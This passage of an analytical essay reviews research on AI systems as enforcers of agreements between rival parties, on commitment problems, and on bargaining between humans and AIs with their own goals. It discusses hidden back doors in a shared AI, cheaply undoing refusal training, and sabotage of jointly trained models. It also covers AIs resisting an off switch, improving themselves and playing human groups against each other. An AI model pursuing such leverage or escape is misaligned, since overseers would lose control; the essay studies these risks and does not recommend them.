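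The model has two phases, before and after each agent knows which program the other has chosen. In the first phase, an agent can make partial commitments and leave the rest open while it learns more. It might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to reason in a particular way. It might also put norms of impartial bargaining into a model specification (a document describing how an AI should behave) that others can audit. An agent may also avoid learning what the other has committed to, because a rigid demand can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it. This is risky because the other agent may do the same.

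DiGiovanni also mentions a "conditional renegotiation wrapper", which developers would keep separate from an agent's basic demands. If party 1 had locked in a demand for 0.7 and party 2 had locked in one for 0.5, wrappers on both sides could let them settle instead of fighting. But the settlement must not reward a party for demanding too much, or both would raise their demands.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It therefore shows what agents might do if they could commit, but not whether they could. The agents may still end up fighting, because the model doesn't assume that they correctly predict each other's commitments.

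### Before the enforcer exists

The enforcer has to be in place before bargaining power shifts. In the example, party 1 accepts a binding share of 0.34 because party 2 would otherwise break off and leave party 1 with 24. One round later, party 1 could secure 56 by itself and would have no reason to accept the enforcer. Party 1 would therefore gain by delaying the enforcer's construction, and party 2 should break off if it expects the delay to last beyond the shift.

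A commenter on *freeing thucydides* objects that as the stakes rise, each side may find the risk of losing intolerable, so that the situation "ends in fire". The commenter asks for an argument that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the risk of one side taking everything.

The post concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, and that one side may win outright before anyone can build and verify such an agreement. But it also points out that higher stakes put more pressure on everyone to negotiate, that enforcement may not need superhuman AI, and that small agreements could quickly grow into comprehensive ones. These points suggest that coordination could speed up, but they don't show that it would happen before one side wins. Forethought proposes that the parties sign early for the same reason, but admits that early agreements would rely on relatively untested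 monitoring and enforcement.

### Knowing what the AI will do

Party 2 needs to know that the shared AI would enforce the agreement against party 1, and that party 1 has no secret AI strong enough to overcome it. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers both very hard to verify. The methods for checking a known system are still immature, and ruling out a secret one might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Training a model to refuse certain requests doesn't always make it behave as its developer intended, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo that training, so party 2 would have to keep checking.

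*freeing thucydides* accepts that inspecting a model's weights does not reveal how it will behave, and that either side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system. But it argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the agreement better than the alternative. Very capable AIs could inspect each other's weights, train a successor together and keep it in joint custody, none of which human institutions can do with human minds.

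Suppose party 2 in the example fears that party 1 has hidden a back door in the AI and could use it to ignore the agreement from the next round on. If party 1's share is 0.34, party 2 expects 66 without a back door and about 24 with one. Breaking off now is worth 56 to party 2, so it should accept only if it is at least 76% sure that there is no back door. That is far short of proof, but still hard to meet when neither side can read the AI's future behaviour from its weights.

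The post also predicts that leaders will trust AI more as it takes over much of the economy and the armed forces. A leader's own systems would negotiate the agreement and explain why it was better than the alternative. But a government that trusts its own AI may not trust one that its rival helped to build. Its own AI would have to be able to detect sabotage in the shared one, so the problem of verification remains.

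*Treaty-Following AI* is partly a response to the worry that monitoring would expose state secrets. If AI agents refused to break a treaty, inspectors could focus on how a state had built its agents and look less closely at what it told them to do. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the agents in use were the ones they had inspected.

### Who trains the successor

An AI enforcer lasts only until someone replaces it. If party 1 can retrain the AI alone, it can leave the agreement out of the next version, so the promise binds for only one round. Requiring both parties to consent prevents this, but it reopens the terms whenever the parties want a better model. DiGiovanni lists the specification of a jointly trained successor among the things AIs might bargain over. Party 1 could refuse any successor that kept the old terms and wait for the old enforcer to fall behind the systems party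 1 was building elsewhere.

*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that each system could refuse to help build a successor unless that successor carried the same guarantee. Any attempt to build an AI outside the agreement could also trigger automatic penalties. According to the paper, the first idea would likely be extremely difficult to carry out, since developers can't yet reliably steer one model, let alone a long series of them. The first idea would also deliberately make the AI's goals hard to change, although developers may need to change them to prevent accidents, and it could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

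The proponents share this last worry. *freeing thucydides* warns that if AIs are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could permanently take everything from everyone else. For private agreements, Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, and letting an agreed future model cancel a deal that was unwise from the start. Two parties sharing an AI could adopt similar clauses. The cap would limit the damage from a mistake. Cancellation would be riskier, because whoever controlled the future model's training could use it to escape the agreement.

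### When the AI has leverage of its own

An AI that can hold party 1 to an agreement may also be able to bargain for itself. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the models of Fearon and Powell to conflict between people and AIs that have their own goals and roughly human-level power. He expects such conflicts to be unusually prone to war. The two sides would probably disagree about their odds of winning, because they would never have fought before and tests of AI abilities are weak evidence of who would win. They would also lack obvious lines that both could respect to keep a war limited, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians.

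His third reason is a commitment problem. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and they may help improve themselves. People therefore can't trust an AI to keep today's bargain once it is much stronger. Some of the things the two sides would bargain over also resemble Fearon's strategic territory, because accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute and permission to improve itself would strengthen it.

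Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift power. But Fearon's result suggests that parties can handle limited, smooth shifts peacefully. The greater danger is a sudden jump in ability, which Goldstein also emphasises. He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. He also suggests more trade between people and AIs, which would give both sides more to lose from a war.

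A shared AI can't enforce an agreement against party 1 if party 1 alone can switch it off, but if nobody can, the AI has leverage over both parties. Requiring both parties' consent to switch it off avoids the first problem but only partly solves the second, because party 1 might refuse to switch off an AI that had begun to favour it.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, formalizes the commitment problem between humans and AI, treating each as a single party. The model has two periods, and after the first, humans can halt the development of more capable, independent AI and keep the present terms. If they don't, the two sides bargain again when the AI is stronger. According to Proposition 5, humans halt whenever they expect less from the second bargain than from the first. They may do so even when some division in the second period would be better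 for both sides than halting.

If the AI can commit in the first period to a share for the second, humans halt only when no division would leave both sides at least as well off as halting and one of them better off. Whenever such a division exists, the AI commits to it, and humans have no reason to halt.

In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI puts a weight of 0.8 on the human payoff and 0.2 on its own goal. Halting gives humans a payoff of 0.95. A more capable AI would make resources so much more productive that 30% of them would give humans the same 0.95, while the AI's payoff would rise from about 0.8 to 14.8. If humans got slightly more than 30%, both sides would gain. But without a commitment, a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power would leave humans with a payoff of about 0.13, so humans would halt and both sides would miss out on the gain.

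An AI that cares enough about humans doesn't need to commit, but in this example it would have to put a weight of at least about 0.995 on the human payoff. A smaller amount of care can make wasteful halts more common, because the AI gives humans better terms in the first period and they then have more to lose in the second. These halts occur in 65% of the second-period conditions Mohseni examined when the AI does not care about humans, in 86% when the weight is 0.8, and in none when it is at least 0.998. The percentages depend on the conditions Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, and the weights depend on how one measures the two payoffs.

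The proposition shows that a commitment is valuable but not how to make one. As Mohseni notes, a commitment device would have to bind a party that might later become smart enough to get around it, and its terms would reflect each side's bargaining power at the time of the agreement. Humans should therefore build it while they can still halt development. Mohseni also argues that any law that still binds an AI after humans have lost their leverage needs an enforcer, which must be either another AI, whose care for humans then matters, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment. A shared AI that enforces its own division depends on such an internal constraint, so the parties would first have to solve at least that part of the alignment problem.

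Two human parties could also weaken each other's position against the AI. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition between them leaves each with only what it would get if bargaining broke down. Suppose either party alone could supply enough chips and electricity to run the shared AI. An AI with its own aims could then deal with whichever party asked for less. To keep their leverage, the parties would need joint control of something the AI could not do without, and each would have to trust the other not to make a separate deal.
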